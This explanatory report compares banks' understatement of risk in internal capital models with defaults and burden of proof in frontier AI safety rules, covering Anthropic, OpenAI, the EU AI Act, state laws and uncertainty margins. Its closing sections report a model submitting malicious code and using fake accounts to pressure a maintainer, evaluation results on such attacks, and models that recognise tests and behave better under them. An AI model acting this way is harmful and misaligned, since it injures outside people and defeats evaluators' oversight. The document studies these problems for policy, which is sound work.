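Large American companies often borrow from a group of banks, so regulators collect several banks' estimates for the same loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these records for 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25 per cent below the median and another's were 69 per cent above it.

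The banks with the least capital tended to report the least risk. When a bank's core capital was one percentage point lower relative to its risk-weighted assets, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower. The gap between the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks could reach one percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculated that a gap that size could change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33 per cent, although a slide presentation of *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* gives a maximum of 20 per cent.

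Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time and found that its risk estimates were lower when its capital was lower. They made the comparison within each bank because bolder banks might both hold less capital and see less danger in their loans. Poor skill is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce errors in both directions. The pattern was also at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loans and could hardly have stayed out of them, which suggests that it does not arise because banks join only the loans they consider unusually safe.

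The researchers' most direct test of whether banks with little capital had better information used the interest rates on the loans. If these banks did, their risk estimates should have explained the rates they set at least as well as other banks' estimates did. Their estimates explained the rates less well, so these banks were apparently pricing loans with information that they had left out of their reports.

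The study has no data on which borrowers failed. It shows that banks with little capital reported less risk than their peers, but the median could be too high or too low. Much of the disagreement between banks may also be unrelated to capital. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and found wide differences in their estimates, but only a few banks that were consistently high or low.

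### Trading losses

Banks also use models to set capital for the shares, bonds and currencies they trade, and errors in these models show up much faster. The usual measure is value at risk. If a bank reports a daily value at risk of $50 million at the 99 per cent level, it should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100. If the bank takes bigger risks, the reported figure should rise, but the number of days on which losses exceed it should not.

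*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts these breaches at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model would produce about 0.63 a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Their reports were therefore more cautious than necessary in calm years.

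The crisis surprised all the banks, so the researchers compared banks with one another in the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. They estimate that such a bank was understating its trading risk by roughly 20 per cent.

Regulators raise a bank's capital requirement when its model proves inaccurate. They normally set the requirement at 3 times the reported risk, but if losses exceed the model's estimate on five or more days in a year, they raise the multiplier in steps, up to 4, and apply closer scrutiny. A bank short of capital may still gain by understating its risk, because it needs less capital immediately and faces the penalty later, if at all.

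Perhaps the banks that lost the most capital in the crisis also happened to have the worst models. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at banks near the threshold of five breaches. A bank already over it has less to lose from another breach, while its model is probably no worse than that of a bank just under it. Banks with four to eight breaches in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer. But the higher group had only 24 observations, and a bank with a bad model will tend to have many breaches in both periods, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the link with capital.

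Banks can understate risk without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital make less conservative choices about how to calculate trading risk, including which type of simulation to use and how long a historical record to draw on.

### The case for models

A single weight for all company loans encourages banks to lend to riskier companies. Suppose that, after expected losses, a bank earns €1 a year on a €100 loan to a safe company and €1.50 on the same loan to a risky one. If both loans require €8 of capital, shareholders earn 12.5 per cent on the safe loan and nearly 19 per cent on the risky one. If an accurate model set the requirement at €4 for the safe loan and €12 for the risky one, the returns would be 25 and 12.5 per cent, and the bank would prefer the safe company.

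The German banks responded to the reform much as intended. Those that adopted models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the rest, especially to firms with low estimated risk. But these were also the firms whose risk the banks understated most. Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform did more harm than good, because the extra lending may have been valuable.

Letting banks use their own models also encouraged them to measure risk. To get approval, a bank needed years of records on its borrowers and a system for using them. Unlike Proposition 65, which companies could satisfy with a label, the rule made banks that wanted approval produce information. The German results suggest that this information improved the ranking of borrowers, even though linking the models to capital requirements distorted estimates of overall risk.

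### The output floor

One remedy is to penalize banks for inaccurate models. Plosser and Santos pointed out that banks faced no specified penalty for poor loan models, and argued that the expected penalty should exceed what a bank saves by understating risk. Supervisors could also supply the models themselves, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever model set their capital requirements.

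In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula gives. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, acknowledged in a summary of the reforms that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when they use their own models. According to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*, disagreement over the floor's level delayed the agreement by a year.

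Suppose the standard formula gives risk-weighted assets of 100 for a bank's loans and the bank's model gives 50. The floor raises the model's figure to 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the bank needs capital of 5.8, compared with 8 under the formula and 4 under the model alone. The bank keeps a little over half of the saving from using its model. If the model gave 80, the floor would have no effect.

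The floor applies to the bank's total, so the bank can keep a low figure for some loans if its figures for others are high enough. If it has a second set of loans, for which the formula gives 100 and the model gives 95, its modelled total is 145. This is exactly 72.5 per cent of the formula total of 200, so the floor adds nothing.

The floor applies whether or not a bank estimates its risk honestly. Once the bank's own models produce a figure below 72.5 percent of the standard formula's, the standard formula determines its capital requirement. Understating risk further then brings no capital relief, but neither does building a better model or lending to safer borrowers in the same category, so the bank again has an incentive to choose the riskier loans within each category.

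### Where the floor stands in 2026

The committee originally wanted countries to phase in the reforms between 2022 and 2027, according to ABA Banking Journal, but most are late. The European Union's floor began at 50 per cent in January 2025, is 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. Britain plans to start its floor in January 2027 and reach the full level in 2030. The largest American banks must calculate their requirements with both the standard formula and their own models, and the stricter result applies.

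The table shows the result for the bank whose model gives 50, assuming the same standard formula everywhere and ignoring temporary concessions for some loans.

| Place | Rule in 2026 | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Floor of 55 per cent | 55 |
| Britain | No output floor yet | 50 |
| United States, largest banks | Stricter of the two calculations | 100 |

In March 2026 American regulators proposed a single, more detailed standard formula for the largest banks. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* explains that the proposal would end the use of banks' own models for loans and for operational risks such as fraud, but keep them for trading, with no output floor. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) expected a final rule later in the year, after comments closed on 18 June. In May,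 Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) reported that the proposal set no date for banks to comply.

If the rule takes effect, a large American bank will no longer be able to reduce its capital requirement for a loan by using its own models to produce better evidence about the borrower. It will still have reason to collect that evidence, because it must decide whom to lend to and what interest to charge.

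## Defaults already at work in frontier AI rules

A bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can replace the standard formula with its own model. The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, have mostly set their own defaults, run the tests that might displace them and judged the results. European law, by contrast, presumes that a model is risky once its developer has used enough computing power to train it, and officials decide whether to lift that presumption.

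### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having established that the model needed them. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold for ASL-3 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

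The default came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version then in force, a model could keep the ASL-2 protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A model whose status was uncertain therefore got the same treatment as one known to be dangerous.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, had met this standard for displacing the default. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests that stand in for steps in making a weapon, and some outside experts who probed it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched at the same time, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold, so Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 under the same rule.

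The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also applied more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so copying them would take a long time. The classifiers use some extra computing power and occasionally block a legitimate question.

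Anthropic wrote that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It did not specify which results would be enough, and it would make the decision itself. It also had little reason to hurry, because the safeguards were fairly cheap and it wanted practice in running them before a model clearly needed them. It also reported that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold. In the earlier model of a firm's decision to test, these conditions correspond to a small gain from a good result and a low chance of a conclusive one.

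### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level. The threshold for that level was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could, but had chosen to be cautious. It then did the same for gpt-5-thinking and explained why in almost the same words.

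OpenAI presented this as a choice, whereas Anthropic's policy required the higher standard unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI also did not say what finding would have led it to switch the safeguards off. The most obvious candidate would be a study in which novices with access to the model did no better than those without it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

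The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so that a model should trigger the alert before it or its successor reaches that level. The gap leaves a margin for uncertainty, but the framework does not specify its size.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, but a margin is hard to check if the company has not said what level of risk it is measured from.

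They also found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A safeguard can then weaken without new evidence that the model is safe, much as American regulators raised nitrosamine limits when a medicine was in danger of running short.

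### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, contained a numerical margin. It called for a sixfold buffer, measured by how far a tested model would have to be scaled up to cross a dangerous threshold. A year later Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It dropped the number in October 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, whereas toxicologists kept their factor of 100 despite similar uncertainty.

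In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

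Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, handles the Opus 4 situation differently. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and the policy no longer describes a way to remove them from a model that proves less capable than feared. The protections were a default that evidence could displace and are now closer to a fixed minimum, although Anthropic can amend the policy if its board agrees.

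For AI systems that might automate research, the burden of proof has moved the other way. Earlier policies required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Under the July policy, the threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it is, so the higher expectations do not apply if Anthropic remains unsure.

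The July policy retains some caution in its definition of the threshold. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI's own contribution is a plausible and substantial cause. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in all. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

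### Just under two

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

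METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that describing the acceleration as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

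The dispute shows that who bears the burden of proof can determine whether a threshold counts as crossed. An uncertain estimate of 1.97 is not "sufficiently far away" from 2, so Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed under the standard that applied to Opus 4, but the same estimate left it uncrossed under the July policy. Anthropic did show its private estimate and its doubts to an outside reviewer, who therefore had more information than the German banks' supervisors did.

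The evidence remained uncertain in November. In a second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A composite of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up.

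Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. Evidence about how quickly a laboratory is improving its models may also show others how to improve theirs, whereas a chemical company can publish a kidney study without revealing how to make the chemical.

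At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

The threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, so the company can treat it as crossed before its measurements are conclusive. The requirement to rule out danger had a similar effect for Opus 4. Crossing the threshold mostly brings more scrutiny and more internal security work. If a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy and publish an assessment. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in certain circumstances,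 such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations.

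Developers often estimate this number by multiplying together the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), the number of word fragments in its training data, and six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it would take 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A developer can make this estimate before training begins, when there is no model to test.

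A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission decides that the provider has not substantiated these arguments, it rejects them and the duties apply. The Act also works in the other direction, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or reach are comparable. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

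These features make the presumption the clearest penalty default in AI law, but the evidence needed to displace it is awkward for a provider to offer. The Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a provider's best argument would usually be that its model falls short of them despite the cost of training it. A company seeking customers and investors may prefer to accept the duties. It could also stop training just below the threshold, much as American agencies learned to keep their projects' expected harm below "significant".

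It is hard to tell whether any provider has contested the presumption, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it receives. A successful challenge would appear only as the model's absence from the list.

### A safety margin without a number

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. As Stelling and colleagues note, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines in advance how much risk it would accept and must include a safety margin when deciding whether a model meets that standard.

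The Code requires the margin to allow for the possibility that a model becomes more capable after the assessment, for instance because users connect it to new tools. The margin must also allow for capabilities that testers missed, past errors in similar assessments, and ways people might get around the safeguards. Uncertainty factors serve much the same purpose in toxicology.

But the Code gives no figure for the margin and no default to use when data are missing. The margin must be "appropriate", and the signatory proposes and justifies it. A company with no data on its chemical knows it must divide by 100, and that good data on one subfactor might reduce the divisor to 66. An AI developer has no such starting point, so it cannot work out how much a better evaluation would reduce its margin, and an official who thinks a margin is too small has no standard figure to cite.

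Under the Code, a provider does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for a given risk if it shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the provider must know enough about how it works to make the comparison. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, allowing for negligible error, and must not differ in design or safeguards in ways likely to increase the risk.

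This concession works like read-across for chemicals. It saves providers time, since simple benchmarks take much less time than a full evaluation, but mainly on smaller versions and minor updates. It doesn't help a company whose model is more capable than any it has assessed before, which is the case that worries regulators most.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers.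 Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

Neither law presumes that a model is dangerous or sets a margin that a developer must keep. A company must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and then do what it said. The state can hold a company to strong safeguards whenever a danger cannot be ruled out if the company's framework requires that, but if the framework requires them only when the company determines that a danger exists, the state can enforce only that weaker promise. Such a law gives a cautious company a reason to write less demanding rules for itself, because it can be fined for breaking any commitment it adds.

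| Rule | What applies without evidence | What displaces it | Who decides | Size of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards | A finding that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | Anthropic | No number |
| OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Stronger safeguards, by choice | Not stated | OpenAI | No number |
| Anthropic's research threshold, July 2026 | No higher expectations until Anthropic determines that it has crossed | Not applicable | Anthropic | No number |
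| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | Duties for systemic risk | Substantiated arguments that the model is an exception | European Commission | No number |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent outside evaluation | Comparison with a safe reference model | The provider, overseen by the AI Office | "Appropriate" |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Duties to publish and report | Nothing | Not applicable | None required |

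The table contains numbers only for triggers. The European duties begin at a set number of operations, but no rule specifies how far below a dangerous level of capability a developer's model has to stay.

### Compute as a trigger

Legislators chose computing power because developers can measure it in advance and officials can verify it more easily than the result of a biology test. It is a proxy for capability only while more capable models need more of it, and better methods weaken that link. Brinsa reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, so something else was making the models improve faster. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms and architectures that get more out of each operation. If the multipliers double, a model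 that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train can be trained with 7.5 × 10^25 and have the same capability.

That model would fall below the line in California and New York. If its developer had trained another model above the line, the developer would still have to publish a framework and report incidents. But some duties apply to individual models, such as California's requirement that a developer publish a report when it releases one, and a frontier model below the line could escape them. A new company that relied on efficient methods might never come under either law, however capable its models.

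Europe's lower threshold is likely to cover more models of this kind. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, is below the American threshold but at five times the European one. This advantage shrinks as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in an illustration in Anthropic's policy, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Soon after that, developers could reach it without triggering the European presumption.

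A fixed threshold can also become too strict as frontier models improve. A model trained with just over 10^25 operations may fall well behind the frontier and still carry the full set of duties until its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate individual models below it, but it first needs evidence about the model, as EPA did about chemicals before 2016.

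## Should AI developers face margins that only evidence can reduce?

A regulator could apply a default factor to frontier AI, as toxicologists do to chemicals. It would multiply the estimated risk from a model by a fixed factor and lower the factor only when the developer supplied evidence about the uncertainty it covers. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else and can test them most cheaply.
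2. If a margin costs developers money, testing will pay.
3. Officials or outside experts can tell good evidence from bad.
4. The margin should therefore stay at full size until evidence reduces it.

Developers have advantages as testers because they hold versions of the model without safeguards, can retrain it, and know what went into it. But Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, write that developers also have "inevitable blindspots" about their own systems. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, write that competition encourages companies to put capabilities ahead of careful safety work, and that companies' secrecy makes their safety claims hard to check.

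### Similar proposals

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this scheme. It recommends that thresholds be set at "highly conservative levels" that can move in response to rigorous assessment, and that developers prove their models are safe. For models whose weights anyone can download, it suggests a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert, because users can easily remove the safeguards.

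They also suggest requiring developers to collect more data when the confidence interval around a measured effect includes the threshold. Suppose novices do 12 percentage points better at a dangerous task with a model's help, the interval runs from 2 to 22, and the threshold is 18. The true effect could be above 18, so the developer has not shown that the model is below the threshold. Four times as many participants would narrow the interval to between 7 and 17 if the average stayed the same, and the model would pass.

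A safety case also puts the burden on the developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product stays below the maximum risk set by a regulator. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In a safety case, the developer argues for its own allowance for uncertainty, whereas a default factor fixes that allowance in advance.

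*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warned that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating AI can lead governments to neglect risks nobody has studied. It called for early regulation to be "evidence-seeking", aimed first at getting people to identify and study the risks. A margin that evidence can reduce would fit that description, though the paper's own proposals concentrated on duties such as documentation and disclosure.

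Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* the same year. They feared that restricting who may build or release powerful models would concentrate the industry in a few companies and make society less resilient. If developers need an expensive study to reduce a margin, the margin could have that effect and also delay useful products.

None of these works proposes a numerical factor whose parts a developer could replace one at a time, though other works may.

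### A factor of ten

Suppose a regulator will let a developer release a model with light safeguards only if the model's annual chance of contributing to a catastrophe is below 60 in a million. The developer's tests suggest a chance of 8 in a million. The regulator multiplies this by 10, gets 80, and requires heavier safeguards.

The factor of 10 is the product of two factors of 3.16, as in the method EPA used for boron. One allows for capabilities that the model has but the tests fail to elicit. The other allows for differences between the tests and real use.

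The developer can study elicitation by giving the model to a skilled team with better tools, more attempts and permission to retrain it. If the model completed 10 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks in the ordinary tests and 18 per cent when the team used it, the measured factor is 1.8. If the team got it to complete 50 per cent, the factor is 5.

| Evidence on elicitation | Elicitation factor | Total factor | Adjusted risk (in a million a year) | Light safeguards allowed? |
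|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 10 | 80 | No |
| Small gap | 1.8 | 5.7 | 46 | Yes |
| Large gap | 5 | 15.8 | 126 | No |

This assumes that risk rises in proportion to the share of tasks a model completes, which may be badly wrong. A model that can do nine of ten steps may be nearly harmless if the tenth is the hard one, but very dangerous once it can do all ten.

The margin gives only some developers a reason to run the study, because only those with initial estimates between 6 and 19 in a million can gain light safeguards from this study alone. A model with a lower estimate passes even with the full factor of 10. One with a higher estimate fails even if the study finds no elicitation gap, because the other factor of 3.16 still puts it over the limit.

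### Would the developer run it?

Suppose the study costs $5 million. Light safeguards are worth $40 million to the developer, because heavy ones slow the model and annoy customers. If the regulator learns of a bad result, the developer loses $20 million, because the larger factor may lead to even heavier safeguards and raise doubts about related models.

A developer that must report every result will run the study only if it thinks the chance of a good result is above 42 per cent, whereas 12.5 per cent is enough if it may hide a bad result. A developer whose estimate falls between those figures would test only if it could hide a bad result, so the regulator would not learn of a large gap under either rule.

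Regulators could instead require the study, as Europe requires standard tests for chemicals. The elicitation question is much the same for every frontier model, so officials could specify the study in advance. The reducible margin would then matter mainly for less standard studies.

Even if a regulator requires developers to measure the elicitation gap, the gap they find will depend on how hard their testers try. A developer that wants a factor of 1.8 instead of 5 can assign the study to a small team with a short deadline. Raman and colleagues list practices that would make this harder, including fine-tuning the model, giving it tools, and letting testers use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. A regulator could keep the default of 3.16 for any study that omitted these practices.

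Raman and colleagues also want to avoid discouraging good-faith measurement, which is hard to do under a two-way rule. In the example, the developer that looks hard and finds a factor of 5 is worse off than one that never looked. They suggest that small detectable increases in capability should prompt further investigation without counting as intolerable. That protects developers that find small effects but not those that find large ones, which a regulator can hardly ignore. Compulsory testing solves more of this problem because a developer's rivals have to test too.

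AI has an advantage over chemicals in that a developer that pays for evidence keeps most of the benefit. A study of one company's model does little for a competitor's, whereas a study of boron helps everyone who sells boron. But this also favours large companies, because developers can't split the cost of a study as companies registering the same chemical can. A developer that would gain only $4 million from light safeguards will not spend $5 million on a study. If the regulator wants small developers to compete, it may have to pay for some of the testing.

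### No record to set the number

Toxicologists can compare their safety factors with measurements on dozens of chemicals. Nobody has a comparable set of AI models for which researchers first estimated the chance of a catastrophe and then observed how often one happened, so any factor chosen for AI, whether 3, 10 or 100, would be a guess.

The factor also needs a risk estimate to multiply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, whereas established fields express risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. Many developers assess only marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline. If the baseline is the models already on sale, each release can appear to add little risk while total risk keeps rising. Multiplying a small marginal risk by ten could still give a small result, so a margin would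 not correct for a badly chosen baseline.

Toxicology's factor of 100 dates from 1954, almost forty years before Renwick used data to subdivide it. A regulator could likewise start with a round number as a policy choice and collect studies that test it. If 30 elicitation studies gave factors mostly between 1.5 and 4, the default of 3.16 would look reasonable, and if many came out above 5, the regulator could raise it. This works for elicitation because researchers can measure both scores. But the studies would not show whether 8 in a million was a sensible estimate.

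That weakness is a reason to apply the factor first to observable quantities, such as the share of dangerous tasks a model completes or how often it breaks its instructions. The result would be less informative than a probability of catastrophe, but harder to make up.

### When a model recognises the test

The factor for differences between tests and use is harder to measure, because a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI then examined whether this was an isolated case and announced the findings in October (AISI, 2026).

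In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cybersecurity puzzle to solve and an opportunity to attack outsiders unconnected to it. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to those outsiders.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
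|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning also included much more frequent suspicions of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would keep to their instructions and limits. Mythos 5's reasoning raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

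The effect can easily exceed a factor of 3.16. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 per cent of test runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 5 per cent of the rest. It then attacks in 1 per cent of test runs overall. If it never suspects a test in real use, it may attack in 5 per cent of cases there, five times the rate under test.

Researchers could try to measure the factor by comparing runs where the model is suspicious with runs where it isn't. But models don't always write down their suspicions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that when researchers looked inside an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, they found signs that it suspected a test without mentioning it in about 29 per cent of transcripts. And if a model is suspicious in every run, researchers have no unsuspicious runs to use for comparison.

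A model may also misbehave because it believes that nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra said its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its 32 per cent figure may overstate how often it would misbehave on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had called its real victim a simulated persona, so a model that believes nobody will be hurt can still attack real people.

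A displacement standard could reflect this by letting bad results raise the factor more easily than good results lower it, much as the World Health Organization accepts weaker evidence for a higher uncertainty factor. A model's answers to direct questions would not be enough to lower the factor. In replays of the July incident, six of the seven models tested often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its notes.

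Multiplying by a factor also fails when the test result is zero, because the product is zero too. Opus 5.5, for example, never delivered malicious code. The regulator could use a statistical upper bound instead. If a model attacks in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate under the same conditions could still be about 1 per cent, and multiplying that by 10 gives 10 per cent. More runs would lower the bound, but they would not show how a model behaves outside tests if it behaved well because it recognised every run as a test.

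Companies can make tests more realistic and can watch what models do in ordinary work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models and monitors them during training and internal use. Records of internal use would be better evidence for this factor than another staged test, though a company's own staff may not ask for the things a criminal would. Until someone finds a reliable measurement, the regulator has good reason to let evidence reduce the elicitation factor but leave this one at its default.

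### Evidence with a short life

Evidence about one AI model may not hold for the next. In the AISI scenarios, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 7 and then 32 per cent over three generations. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A developer that had earned a smaller margin with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 should not have kept it for the next model.

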